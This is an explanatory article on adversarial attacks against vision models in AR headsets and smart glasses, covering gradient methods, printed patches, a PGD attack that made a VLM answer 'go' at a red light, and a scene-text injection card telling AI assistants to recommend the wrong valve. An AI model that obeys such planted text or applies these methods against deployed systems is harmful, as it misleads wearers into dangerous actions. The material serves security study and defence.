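# Adversarial perturbations against computer vision in augmented and mixed reality headsets

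## How a headset turns camera images into labels, maps and overlays

Augmented and mixed reality headsets add overlays (virtual text, images or objects) to the wearer's view of the real world. Smart glasses are lighter devices with a camera, microphones and speakers, and some have a small display. Both depend on computer vision, software that extracts information from images. It estimates where the wearer is, finds and names the objects in view, and lets an assistant answer questions about them. An attacker can make this software err by changing the scene in front of the camera or the image data after capture. An adversarial perturbation is a change the attacker chooses to make a model give a wrong output.

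In a hypothetical example, a maintenance worker faces a wall of similar valves and has to close the one that feeds cooling water to a pump. Her headset app shows a name over each valve and an arrow to the right one, and she can ask it questions aloud. Companies already use headsets for related work. Meta's *Explore a New Era of Mixed Reality with the Passthrough Camera API* describes how CGS Immersive uses a Quest 3S headset to analyse and troubleshoot servers.

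### From the camera to the overlay

The sensor in a forward-facing camera turns light from the valves into a grid of pixels, each with its own colour values. An image processor then adjusts exposure and colour, reduces noise and may correct lens distortion. Blur, exposure and compression can all weaken an attacker's pattern before it reaches any model.

One use of the images is to work out the headset's pose, meaning its position and the direction it faces. Most headsets do this with SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which estimates the device's position while building a map of the surroundings. The software picks out keypoints, distinctive image points such as the corner of a pipe bracket, and finds them again in later frames. If keypoint *i* has map position *Xᵢ* and appears at pixel *uᵢ*, the software looks for the pose *T* that minimises

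Σᵢ ‖*uᵢ* − π(*T Xᵢ*)‖²

where π is the camera's projection of a 3D point onto the image. In words, the best pose is the one from which the mapped points would appear closest to where the camera actually recorded them.

Small errors add up as the worker walks around. When she returns to the valve wall, the software can recognize the place by matching the current view to a stored one, then correct the errors that have built up in the map. This step is called loop closure, and it distorts the map if the match is wrong.

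Headsets usually combine cameras with motion sensors for tracking. In Apple's *visionOS Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session, Vision Pro engineers said that SLAM and hand tracking use a blend of sensors. Apps receive the pose already computed, so one tracking error can reach every app on the device.

A separate set of models deals with what the objects are. A classifier takes an image and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. A common last step turns the raw scores *z* into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

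*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The number attached to the winning label is its confidence score. A detector returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds, while a segmentation model labels every pixel and so traces an object's outline. Our worker's app might discard every box that scores below 0.5. An attacker could then make a valve's label disappear by lowering its score to 0.49, without making the detector choose a different label. A model can also give a wrong label a high score, such as 0.95.

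To place an arrow in the room, the app also needs the distance to the valve. Some headsets calculate it from the images of two cameras. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart and have a focal length of *f* pixels, a point that shifts by *d* pixels between the two images is at depth *Z* = *fB/d*. If *f* is 800 pixels and *B* is 6.4 cm, a valve 2 m away shifts by 25.6 pixels, and a matching error of one pixel changes the depth estimate by about 8 cm. Other devices measure depth with a dedicated sensor or estimate it from one image with a trained model.

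Some apps also query a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text together and answers in text. Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Evil Vizier*, reviewed more than 95 papers on headsets and glasses that use language models and described a common flow in which the device processes its sensor data, sends a query with text and perhaps an image, and turns the response into an overlay or speech. In a reactive system, the wearer starts the query, often with a wake word. A proactive system sends queries in the background, at intervals or when a new object comes into view, so the worker may not know that it has sent a picture of the valve wall.

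Finally, the headset draws the overlay using the label, the valve's position in the room and the latest pose. Meta's *Passthrough Camera API Overview*, updated in April 2026, gives a capture delay of 20 to 40 milliseconds for the Quest 3 and 3S. A worker turning her head at 100 degrees a second turns it 3 degrees in 30 milliseconds, which is about 10 cm at a distance of 2 m. The app has to pair each frame with the pose at the moment of capture, or the arrow will lag behind the valve even without an attack.

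### Passthrough, see-through and the wearer's own eyes

In a passthrough headset, such as the Quest 3 or Vision Pro, cameras film the surroundings and the wearer watches the video on screens inside the device. An optical see-through headset, such as Microsoft's HoloLens 2, has clear lenses and adds only the overlay. XREAL's Aura, a pair of wired glasses, also works this way, and the company advertises a direct view of the world "without camera passthrough".

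In *Stealthy and Practical Multi-modal Attacks on Mixed Reality Tracking* (2024), Chandio, Bashir and Anwar explained that an attacker who wants to lead a wearer off course can manipulate both the tracking system and the displayed video if the headset is opaque. The attacker can manipulate only the tracking on a see-through headset, because the wearer sees the world directly rather than through a camera.

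On passthrough devices, the effect of tampering also depends on where it happens. System software sends camera video to the screens, and an app may receive its own copy of the frames. Malicious code that alters only the app's copy can put a false name over a valve, but the picture of the valve stays intact and the worker can still read the metal tag on it. Code that intercepts the frames before they are copied to the app can change both the label and the picture. It could show an open valve as closed, and the worker would have to lift the headset to find out.

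The two copies cover different areas. According to Meta, the app's image on the Quest 3 covers less than the wearer can see, so a warning sign at the edge of the worker's view may never enter the frame that the detector or VLM receives.

None of this protects the wearer from a change to the scene itself. In both designs, a printed pattern stuck beside the valve reaches the camera, and the wearer can see it too. Smart glasses without a display are simpler because the wearer sees the world directly, so a corrupted image can affect her only through what the assistant tells her.

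### Where the work happens, and what apps can read in late 2026

Pose tracking and drawing normally run on the headset or on a computing unit wired to it, because a delay makes overlays drift out of place. Recognition can also run remotely. Quest developers can run a vision model on the headset's own chip or pay for one in the cloud, as UploadVR noted when Meta opened its store to apps that read the cameras.

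Those apps used to receive only data that the system had derived from the images, such as hand positions and a 3D mesh of the room with boxes around the furniture, as UploadVR's *Meta Support Page Suggests Quest's Passthrough API Is Imminent* explained. With the wearer's permission, an app on a Quest 3 or 3S can now read the left and right forward-facing colour cameras at up to 1280 × 1280 pixels, 60 times a second. Developers can build tools that Meta never thought of, such as a valve detector, but each app then uses its own model, and Meta can't vouch for how any of them behaves under attack.

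Apple controls camera access more tightly. *Accessing the main camera* says an app needs a licence file, an entitlement that Apple grants on application and the wearer's consent to get frames from the left and right main cameras. *Building spatial experiences for business apps with enterprise APIs for visionOS* limits this route to business use and lists a further entitlement for the combined feed of the real world and virtual content. Apps for people with disabilities have a separate route, as an Apple engineer told EinarJohnson in *ALS patient accessbility app, camera access request*. Visual Intelligence, Apple's assistant feature for questions about what the wearer is looking at, runs at system level and shares no information with outside apps, according to the Apple panel. An app that never receives a frame can't leak or alter one, but a misleading scene still reaches the system's own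 models.

On Android XR, Google's operating system for headsets and glasses, apps can read the headset's world-facing camera once the user grants the ordinary camera permission, as on phones. Google confirmed this to The Ghost Howls (2025) and to Android Authority. According to Google's *Understand permissions for XR*, apps need a separate permission for object tracking, surface detection and persistent anchors (fixed points to which an app attaches an overlay), and another for depth images. The first wired glasses on the system are XREAL's Aura, which Izadi (2026) announced on 28 October in *XREAL AURA*. According to XREAL's *A New Era of XR Begins*, the glasses have world-facing sensors on the frame, and a separate unit does the heavy computing.

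With smart glasses, the phone does much of the processing. When Meta announced its developer toolkit, Road to VR's *New Meta Developer Tool Enables Third-parties to Bring Apps* reported that outside developers' apps for Meta's glasses run on the phone, which can process a photo and send back a spoken recommendation. Version 1.0 of the toolkit streams video at no more than 720 × 1280 pixels and 30 frames a second. When bandwidth is limited, it lowers the resolution and then the frame rate, and it compresses each frame to fit, according to Meta. A finely detailed pattern that fools a detector on a clean image may not fool it after the image has been reduced and compressed.

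Even the wearer's position can be computed off the device. Meta's *Build Apps that See, Hear, and Respond* mentions a prototype by MultiSet AI that locates the wearer by streaming frames from the glasses to MultiSet's own visual positioning service.

Google's first Android XR smart glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026 with a 12-megapixel ultra-wide camera, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Android XR* (2026). Shrivastava (2026) reported in *Google IO 2026*, from the preview in May, that the glasses work as a companion to a phone and that wearers can ask Google's Gemini model about street signs or landmarks in front of them. A worker's question about a valve might therefore pass through one computer or three, depending on which device she is wearing.

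### Three ways to send the worker wrong

Suppose the detector labels the drain valve as the cooling-water valve, with a confidence score of 0.93. Tracking works perfectly, so the arrow stays steady over the drain valve as the worker walks around it. Unless she checks the metal tag, this stability gives her a reason to trust the wrong label.

Even when the detector names every valve correctly, the headset can draw overlays in the wrong place. If its estimate of its own direction is off by 5 degrees, an overlay 2 m away shifts by about 17 cm. With valves 20 cm apart, an arrow meant for one valve ends up almost on the next. Overlays at similar distances shift the same way, so an attentive worker may notice the error.

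A tracking error doesn't always misplace an overlay, such as an arrow pointing to a valve. If the app located the valve in a recent camera frame and stored its position using the same faulty estimate of the headset's pose, a constant error cancels out when the app draws the arrow. The arrow appears in the wrong place if the error changes between storing and drawing, or if the valve's position comes from another source, such as a plan of the plant or a map made earlier by another headset. Experiments that report only the pose error therefore don't show how far an overlay would move.

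The third failure may not show on the display. The worker asks whether she can close the valve while the pump is running, and the VLM answers yes although the plant's procedure forbids it. The labels and arrow are all correct, and the fluent spoken answer comes without a confidence score. On glasses without a display, she gets only the spoken answer.

One of these failures can also lead to another. Zhang and colleagues warn that corrupted input can enter at different stages of the systems they surveyed, many of which chain several models together. If the detector boxes the drain valve by mistake and the app sends only that part of the image to the VLM, the VLM may give an accurate answer about the wrong valve.

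### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

How an attacker causes such an error depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, can compute a gradient. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how much a score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker can use this to guide the search for a harmful pattern instead of searching blindly.

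Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's parameters and black-box when the attacker doesn't. A black-box attacker may be able to submit images and study the model's outputs. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

Where a model runs affects which of these is realistic. A VLM on a company's server is normally a black box to outsiders. A detector inside an app is easier to get at, since an attacker can install the same app on another headset and try to extract the model. If the developer used a freely downloadable detector, the attacker doesn't need to extract it. Chandio and colleagues similarly assume, for attacks on tracking, that the attacker can't open up the victim's headset or its firmware but can buy a similar headset and study how its sensors and software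 behave.

Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker achieves a stated goal. The rate therefore depends on the goal. Suppose that in 70 of 100 trials the detector fails to label the cooling-water valve, and that in 20 of those 70 it gives that label to the drain valve instead. The rate is 70% if the attacker wanted any mistake, and 20% if the attacker wanted the drain valve mislabeled so that the user would close it.

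It matters just as much whether a trial is one frame or one visit to the valve wall. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that fools the detector in a tenth of the frames does so about three times a second. But an app that waits for several frames to give the same result before moving the arrow might never point at the wrong valve.

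## What an adversarial perturbation is and how one is computed

Take a single frame of the valve wall. The detector receives it as a long list of numbers *x*, with one number each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. Cameras usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and models often divide them by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The attacker adds a second list, δ (delta), which raises some of the numbers and lowers others. If *f* is the model and *y* is the correct label, an untargeted attack succeeds when

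*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the largest size the attacker may use. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label *t* beforehand and needs *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*. The attacker needs a targeted attack to get the worker to close the drain valve, because the detector has to give that valve a specific wrong label.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes how researchers in 2014 got a classifier to label several images as ostriches by changing each one too slightly for people to notice.

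How small a change is depends on the measure. A common one is the largest change to any single number, maxᵢ |δᵢ|. With a limit of ε = 2/255, the attacker may alter every number in the frame, but none by more than two brightness steps. Another measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a few large changes if the rest are tiny. For adversarial patches, experimenters usually let δ take any value inside one region and keep it at zero elsewhere.

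*Securing Virtual Reality Experiences* (Kundu, Denton et al., 2025) adds the condition that *f*(*x*) = *y*, meaning that the model gave the right answer before the change. Without this condition, frames that the detector already got wrong could count as successful attacks.

An attacker who puts up a sticker doesn't choose δ directly, because δ depends on how the camera captures the sticker and changes with every step the worker takes. The limit therefore has to apply to the object, for example to the size of the sticker.

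### What falls outside the definition

The formula alone is too broad because it also fits natural errors. If a lamp over the valve wall fails and the detector confuses two valves, the image has changed and the label is wrong, but nobody chose the change. Experimenters need to count natural errors too, so they can separate them from the effect of the attack. If the detector misses the valve in 8 of 100 frames without an attack and in 11 of 100 with one, the attack accounts for only about three of the 11 misses.

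A fogged lens or a broken sensor is also accidental, but an attacker can cause a similar failure by shining a lamp into the camera until the frame turns white. This satisfies the formula because the detector no longer finds the valve, but a person couldn't find it in the white frame either. Adversarial perturbations are odd because the model gets the answer wrong even though the image still contains enough information to get it right. It is therefore useful to add the condition that a careful person would still label the changed image correctly.

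Now suppose the attacker hangs a "cooling water" tag on the drain valve. The detector gives the wrong name, so the attack counts as a success under the formula, but the worker would read the tag and make the same mistake. Under the extra condition, this is ordinary deception, because it fools a person as well as the model. Checking the pipe against the plant's drawings would help, but a model that reads better would not, because reading the tag correctly causes the error.

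A card with instructions for AI assistants to recommend the drain valve is different, because the worker would ignore them but a VLM might follow them. This attack, called scene-text injection, can meet both conditions, but researchers usually study it separately because the attacker writes ordinary words and may not need to compute anything.

A sticker could both carry a computed pattern and cover the valve's metal tag. An experimenter can separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the tag by repeating the trial with a plain sticker of the same size.

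A false overlay attack changes what the headset draws in order to deceive the wearer. *Is It Real?* (2026) tested four such deceptions on a Vision Pro with 26 participants, and none required a vision model to make a mistake. Each deception changed the behaviour of 85% to 100% of the participants.

Other attacks on headsets don't alter the input. Heo, Lee and Kim (2026), in *GAZELEAK*, used video of a wearer's head movements to infer passcodes that the wearer entered by looking at them. The attack in *EyeSpy* (2026) estimated where six wearers of a Varjo XR-4 headset were looking. Both attacks breach privacy. *SecureGaze* (2025) addresses backdoor attacks on gaze estimation, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself so that a chosen trigger later produces an error.

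### From a weighted sum to projected gradient descent

The easiest model to attack on paper is a weighted sum. Suppose a detector decides whether a valve is present from the score

*s* = Σᵢ *wᵢxᵢ* + *b*

where each *wᵢ* is a weight that the model learned and *b* is a constant. Adding δ to the image shifts the score by Σᵢ *wᵢδᵢ*. An attacker who wants the score to fall should lower *xᵢ* by ε wherever the weight is positive and raise it by ε wherever the weight is negative. Every term then pushes the same way, and the score falls by ε Σᵢ |*wᵢ*|.

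An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 numbers. Assume that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001 and that ε is 2/255. The score then falls by

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

although each number contributes less than a hundred-thousandth on average.

Whether a change of 1.18 is enough depends on how confident the model was. If the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), the change lowers a detection's confidence from 0.60 to 0.32, and our worker's app would discard it. A confidence of 0.93 drops only to 0.80, but with ε = 5/255 it drops to 0.41.

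Random noise of the same size barely changes this model's output. If each number moves up or down by 2/255 at random, and all the weights have magnitude 0.001, most of the contributions cancel out and the output typically shifts by about 0.003. A developer who tests a detector on noisy footage therefore learns little about how it would perform against a computed perturbation.

The sum also shows why an attacker with a small sticker wants strong colours. If the sticker covers 1% of the image and the weights there are of average size, changes of 2/255 can shift the score by only 0.012, while changes of 0.5, such as from mid-grey to black or white, can shift it by 0.75.

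A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but for small enough changes it usually behaves much like one. Let *L*(*x*, *y*) be the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. A common choice is −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. For a small δ,

*L*(*x* + δ, *y*) ≈ *L*(*x*, *y*) + Σᵢ *gᵢδᵢ*

where *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss for number *i* and does the job that the weights did before. The attacker wants the loss to rise, so the best choice is +ε where *gᵢ* is positive and −ε where it is negative:

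δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which requires a single gradient calculation. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces *y* with *t* and reverses the sign, so that the loss for the chosen label falls.

The approximation gets worse as the change grows. A number that raised the loss at first may lower it a few brightness steps later, when all the other numbers have moved too. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient again after each one:

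*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

The projection Π pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the range from 0 to 1. (This version climbs, since it raises the loss, but the name has stuck.)

Suppose one number starts at 0.500, with ε = 0.008 and α = 0.003. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.503, 0.506 and then 0.509, which the projection cuts to 0.508. If the gradient then turns negative, the number drops to 0.505. FGSM would have moved it to 0.508 in one step and stopped.

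The headset experiments below also use two related methods. MI-FGSM takes several steps and keeps a running average of the gradients, so one unusual gradient has less influence on the direction. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of working within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Developers can also use these methods to defend a model by training it on perturbed examples, which is called adversarial training.

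All of these calculations need the model's parameters, although a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by submitting many slightly different images.

### A red light and the answer "go"

NVIDIA applied PGD to PaliGemma 2, an openly available VLM. The version it used takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the attacker can change 150,528 numbers, as in the example above. NVIDIA gave the model a picture of a red traffic light with the question "should I stop or go?", and the model answered "stop".

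A vision-language model (VLM) writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a short list of labels. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. In NVIDIA's example, the answer was one token long, so NVIDIA could treat the vocabulary as a very long list of labels. It set the loss to the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go" and changed the image step by step to lower it.

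| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

By the last step, the gap of 8.1 made "go" more than 3,000 times as probable as "stop".

NVIDIA then used "eject" as the target and got that answer too. A developer who planned only for "stop" and "go" might not have decided how the software should handle "eject". The valve app could reject any answer that isn't the name of a valve, but it would still accept the name of the wrong valve.

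The attack required full access to the model, the exact wording of the question and control of every pixel in the image. A wearer words her questions differently each time, and attackers normally can't inspect a model that runs on a company's server. They also rarely control the whole image, as NVIDIA notes. NVIDIA tried changing only a white square, to imitate a sticker, and found that the result depended on placing the square exactly, to the pixel. Such a sticker would probably fail in the real world unless the attacker optimised it over many shifts, rotations and changes of brightness.

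### What each attacker controls

An attacker who places stickers in the plant faces different limits from one who has code on the worker's phone, even if both start from the same equations.

| The attacker controls | Possible change | Main limits | Can the wearer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Adds a printed pattern, an object or writing | Distance, angle, blur and lighting; one object has to work in many frames | Yes, though it may look harmless |
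| The light | Projects a pattern onto an object or shines light into the camera | Needs a clear line to the object or camera; strong daylight can drown it out | Usually, if the light is visible |
| An application | Alters the frames or sensor readings that the app receives | The permissions that the code holds | Not if only the app's copy changes |
| The network link | Alters frames on their way to a phone or server | Encryption, compression and the time available per frame | Only through a wrong answer or overlay |

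Code in an ordinary app must exploit another flaw to take control of the system software and, on a passthrough headset, perhaps what the wearer sees. Meta (2023) described one such flaw, which its own security team found in the Quest 2's software in 2021 and which never reached production. The team started from an app without special privileges and used the flaw to run its code inside VR Runtime, a privileged service that the headset's apps rely on.

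An attacker can also get onto the device itself through a wireless link. At the security conference OffensiveCon, Baz and Guzu presented a flaw in the Bluetooth software of Meta's first-generation smart glasses that let them run code remotely.

### If the attacker is already inside

One objection to digital perturbations is that an attacker who can alter the pixels inside a headset could replace the whole image, so limiting the change seems pointless. An attacker who controls the valve app could even ignore the detector and have the app write "cooling water" over the drain valve.

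The objection is right for an attacker with that much control. A perturbation is useful when the attacker can change the image but not what happens to it afterwards, for instance because the model runs on a server the attacker can't break into.

Even then, the attacker needs a reason to keep the change small. On a passthrough headset, one good reason is to hide it from the wearer, if the altered frames also go to her screens. A substituted picture of the wall would freeze or jump when she turned her head, but she would be unlikely to notice a change of two brightness steps. If the attacker alters only the app's copy of the frames, he no longer has to hide the change from the wearer, though a supervisor who reviews the stored frames might still notice a crude substitution.

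Software can check the images too. With the dimensions in the earlier example, a valve 2 m away should appear about 26 pixels apart in the left and right cameras, and the picture should move in step with the headset's motion sensors. A forger has to reproduce both effects in every frame. A small perturbation keeps the real frame's geometry and timing, so the attacker needs almost no extra work to pass these checks. It may fail others, for example if the app compares the labels from both cameras and the attacker has fooled the detector on only one.

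A forger can also use code that pastes a realistic picture of the cooling-water tag onto the drain valve. This leaves the rest of the frame intact and needs no gradient. The need to pass consistency checks is therefore a reason to prefer small or local edits, of which adversarial perturbations are only one kind.

The best answer to the objection is that an attacker may control only part of the input. NVIDIA gives the example of an AI agent that works from screenshots, in which the attacker controls only a banner advertisement. On a headset, the equivalent might be one web page in a floating window, if the assistant receives the combined view of the room and the virtual content. The attacker can't replace the frame or change the label, and has to produce the desired answer by altering only the pixels in that window.

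Digital experiments are also useful without a realistic attacker, because they show how a model behaves under the worst change within a given limit. But their success rates apply only if an attacker has access to the image, and whether anyone can get that access on a particular device has to be established separately.

### Code on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

In *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses* (November 2026), pamoutaf describes running her own software on a borrowed pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. To let an outside developer's phone app use the glasses, Meta's phone app installs a helper program on them. Firmware versions up to and including 126 didn't check that the helper came from Meta. She used Frida, a tool for altering programs while they run, to make the phone send her own program instead.

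The glasses have no screen, so she had her program beep four times when it was ready for a connection and six times when something went wrong. She then connected from the phone over the Wi-Fi link the glasses use to transfer photos, and could type commands that ran on the glasses.

Those commands ran with the rights of an ordinary app, and the only extra group listed for its account was for network access. pamoutaf was still looking for a way to get higher privileges when she lost the connection after about five days.

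Version 127 added a check of the helper's digital signature. According to Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, a settings file supplied by the phone turned this check on or off. The glasses didn't verify that the file was unaltered, so changing one byte switched the check off. Cybernews' *Watch Me* reports that Meta now seems to have blocked this bypass too.

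Arntz notes that the attacker in this case is whoever controls the paired phone. He warns that malicious software with access to the camera or stored recordings could send footage to a server, but adds that the research didn't demonstrate this. Cybernews restates his warning as "complete control of the device", but a command line with an ordinary app's rights doesn't give that much control.

Neither report describes an altered camera frame or a model that gave a wrong answer because of one. To attack the worker's assistant this way, someone would still have to access the live frames, change them before they left the glasses, and find a perturbation that works on a model whose parameters Meta keeps private. An attacker who controls the phone may not need the glasses, since outside developers' apps process their images on the phone.

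### Attacks on eye and head data

Researchers have tested gradient attacks on a worn headset, but the task was estimating cybersickness, which doesn't involve the scene. Cybersickness is the nausea and disorientation that some people feel in virtual reality. A model can estimate how severe it is from the wearer's eye and head movements, and the software can then blur the picture or narrow the field of view to reduce it. An attacker who makes the model output "none" prevents the software from making these adjustments.

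Ahmed, Kundu and Hoque (2025), in *Adversarial VR*, built a test system around an HTC Vive Pro Eye virtual reality headset and a maze game. They attacked two models with MI-FGSM, PGD and C&W. C&W reduced the accuracy of one model, a Transformer, by a factor of 5.94.

The documentation for the code, dependable-cps' *Adversarial VR*, shows that these models take a list of measurements from the headset, such as the openness of each eye and the wearer's velocity, rather than an image. The training data, described in dependable-cps' *MazeSick Dataset*, came from the eye and head movements of 60 people in virtual mazes. So δ changes numbers the trackers have already computed, and the result doesn't show that a pattern in front of a camera could have the same effect. An attack on a model that predicts cybersickness from vision alone, like the one Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards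 Consumer-Grade Cybersickness Prediction*, would be closer to the image attacks described above.

The server that hosts the model also computes the perturbation, and a researcher chooses the attack by editing a line of code, so the experimenters did not have to break into anything. dependable-cps warns that C&W in particular takes a lot of computation and may delay the response, which would matter to an attacker working on live data.

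In an earlier study by Kundu and colleagues, one of the models, an LSTM (a network designed for sequences), classified cybersickness into four levels with 91% accuracy on a dataset from 27 people. FGSM with ε = 0.1 cut this to 52%. PGD, with the same limit and 20 steps of 0.01, cut it to 28%, so recalculating the gradient made a large difference. C&W cut it to 16%, below the 25% that random guessing would achieve.

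Perturbations computed on other networks transferred unevenly to the LSTM. Those computed on a GRU lowered its accuracy to 80% with FGSM, 42% with PGD and 37% with C&W. FGSM perturbations computed on a third network barely lowered it, to 89%.

Kundu and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, but for this model and dataset they report correlations of only 0.17 to 0.26 between the original and altered data, where identical data would give 1. It is also unclear who would notice a change, since a wearer never looks at the stream of eye-openness readings. The size of the change therefore matters mainly if software checks the stream.

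They then put 30 volunteers on a virtual roller coaster, again with a Vive Pro Eye, and asked them every 30 seconds to rate their discomfort from 0 to 10. The attacker in this test had full knowledge of the model.

| Condition | Mean discomfort |
|---|---|
| No attack | 1.89 |
| Attack | 4.89 |
| Attack, with a detector that discards suspicious data | 1.91 |

The running text gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.12 to 2.69 for the attack, which can't be right because it excludes the mean of 4.89. The paper's table gives 4.26 to 5.54, which fits. The detector's good result also calls for some caution, because its developers trained it on the same three attacks and acknowledge that it may miss new ones.

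The study shows that a wrong model output can make a wearer feel ill, but it leaves open whether the attacker needed a gradient to cause this. Someone who can rewrite the data stream could instead replay readings from a person who feels fine, and the volunteers never tried a condition like that.

Gaze estimation is a vision task when it starts from images of the eyes or face. *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2021) attacked models of this kind and measured how far the estimated direction moved from the true one. On a headset controlled by gaze, an error of 3 degrees would move the selected point by about 5 cm at a distance of 1 m, which is enough to select the wrong button. But the eye cameras sit inside the headset, where a sticker on the wall is out of their view, and Heo and colleagues note that outside software has no access to the eye tracker on headsets such as the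 Vision Pro.

*Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling* (2020) covers a later stage, in which a classifier uses a person's eye movements to guess what type of document they are reading. As in the cybersickness tests, the perturbation alters eye-movement data. Of these attacks on eye data, only those in the two cybersickness studies were demonstrated on a running headset.

Camera-based hand tracking is more exposed because the cameras that follow the wearer's hands also see the surroundings, so a pattern on a glove or sleeve would at least enter their view. The closest experiment used a handheld controller instead. In *False Reality* (2025), volunteers wearing a PICO 4 headset steered a robotic arm with the controller while an ultrasonic speaker played about 50 cm away. The sound disturbed the position data and pushed the end of the arm off course by 0.626 m on average,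 with a reported success rate of 100%. Because the attack used sound and no image, the result gives little indication of whether a computed pattern would mislead a camera-based hand tracker.

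## Printed patterns seen by a moving camera

An attacker who can't touch the worker's headset can still print a pattern and tape it beside the drain valve. The pattern stays the same, but the camera's view of it changes as she moves. NVIDIA's sticker-like white square had to be positioned to the exact pixel, which an attacker can't arrange for a camera on a moving head.

*The Translucent Patch* (2020) lists early examples of adversarial patterns, including eyeglass frames meant to defeat face recognition, stop signs with printed patterns that the Faster R-CNN detector missed, and a patch on a small cardboard plate that got past the YOLOv2 detector. But *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) tested printed patches in a desert against detectors trained on aerial and satellite images, and found them "entirely ineffective".

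### What is left of the pattern when it reaches the model

A printer can't reproduce every colour in the attacker's file, and strong colours often come out duller. The room's lighting then changes the print's apparent colour and brightness. The camera's processing weakens the pattern further, and the app usually shrinks the frame before passing it to a detector.

Distance removes even more detail. Take an illustrative camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 80 degrees. Its focal length in pixels is

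*f* = 640 / tan 40° ≈ 763

and a patch of width *W* that faces the camera from a distance *Z* spans *fW/Z* pixels. A 20 cm patch therefore spans about 76 pixels at 2 m and 31 at 5 m. If the app shrinks the frame to a width of 640 pixels, only 38 and 15 are left. An attacker who designed the patch as a grid of 300 × 300 coloured dots would find that, at 2 m, each pixel the detector receives blends about 8 × 8 of them. Fine detail turns into a flat average colour.

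Viewing the patch from the side shrinks it further in the image. At 60 degrees from straight on, it looks half as wide, while its height hardly changes. Head movement also blurs it. If the worker turns her head at 100 degrees a second and the camera exposes each frame for 5 milliseconds, the image smears by about 7 pixels.

### Optimising the pattern over many views

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls the standard method for attacks that have to work on physical objects. Instead of raising the model's loss on one image, the attacker raises its average over many simulated views. If *q* is the pattern and *A*(*q*, *x*, *v*) is the image *x* with the pattern pasted in under viewing conditions *v*, the attacker looks for the *q* that maximises

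E[*L*(*A*(*q*, *x*, *v*), *y*)] − λ*N*(*q*) − μ*V*(*q*)

E stands for the average over randomly drawn images and conditions. In each round, the software draws a batch of images and a set of conditions for each. In one image, for example, the pattern might be rotated by 12 degrees, shrunk to a third of its size and darkened. The software pastes the pattern into each image under these conditions, computes how each printed colour should change to raise the loss, averages these gradients and adjusts the colours slightly in the resulting direction.

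Suppose one pattern lowers a valve's confidence score to 0.1 from a single viewpoint but leaves it at 0.9 from four others, while a second pattern lowers it to 0.4 from all five. The second ranks better under EOT because its average score across the viewpoints is 0.40, compared with 0.74 for the first. In an app that discards detections scoring below 0.5, the second pattern hides the valve from all five viewpoints, while the first hides it from only one.

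The other two terms keep the pattern printable and smooth. The non-printability score is

*N*(*q*) = Σᵢ Πⱼ |*qᵢ* − *cⱼ*|

where the *cⱼ* are colours the printer can produce. If the colour of a dot matches any of them, one factor is zero and the dot adds nothing to the penalty. *V*(*q*), called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring dots, so it favours larger areas of similar colour, which survive blur better. The weights λ and μ set how much each term matters.

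In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) measured how much each component of patch optimization contributes. They built 3D reconstructions of real scenes from photographs, attached patches to objects in them and rendered the result from many viewpoints. Patches made without EOT rarely worked from any viewpoint but the original. Most of EOT's benefit came from simulating geometric changes such as rotation, scale and perspective, while simulating blur or camera noise alone achieved almost nothing. The printability term made little difference, and the smoothness term helped slightly. But the patches were never printed, so the comparison doesn't show whether an attacker should drop the printability term.

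### Hiding, relabelling and inventing objects

The loss determines what kind of mistake the patch causes. To hide an object, the attacker lowers the detector's confidence score for it below the app's threshold. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, attack two further parts of the detector. One term in their loss moves the predicted box away from the person's true position. Another targets non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector keeps its highest-scoring box for an object and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

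The paper's explanation of this last term is doubtful. The term is meant to make the boxes suppress one another, but minimising it pushes them apart, and boxes that overlap less are more likely to survive. The term also includes the boxes' confidence scores, so it may help by lowering those instead.

To change a label, the attacker raises the score of a chosen wrong label. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) includes a small test of this kind on a bottle, using a printed patch optimised entirely in simulation. Without the patch, the detector YOLOv5 recognised the bottle with a confidence above 0.90.

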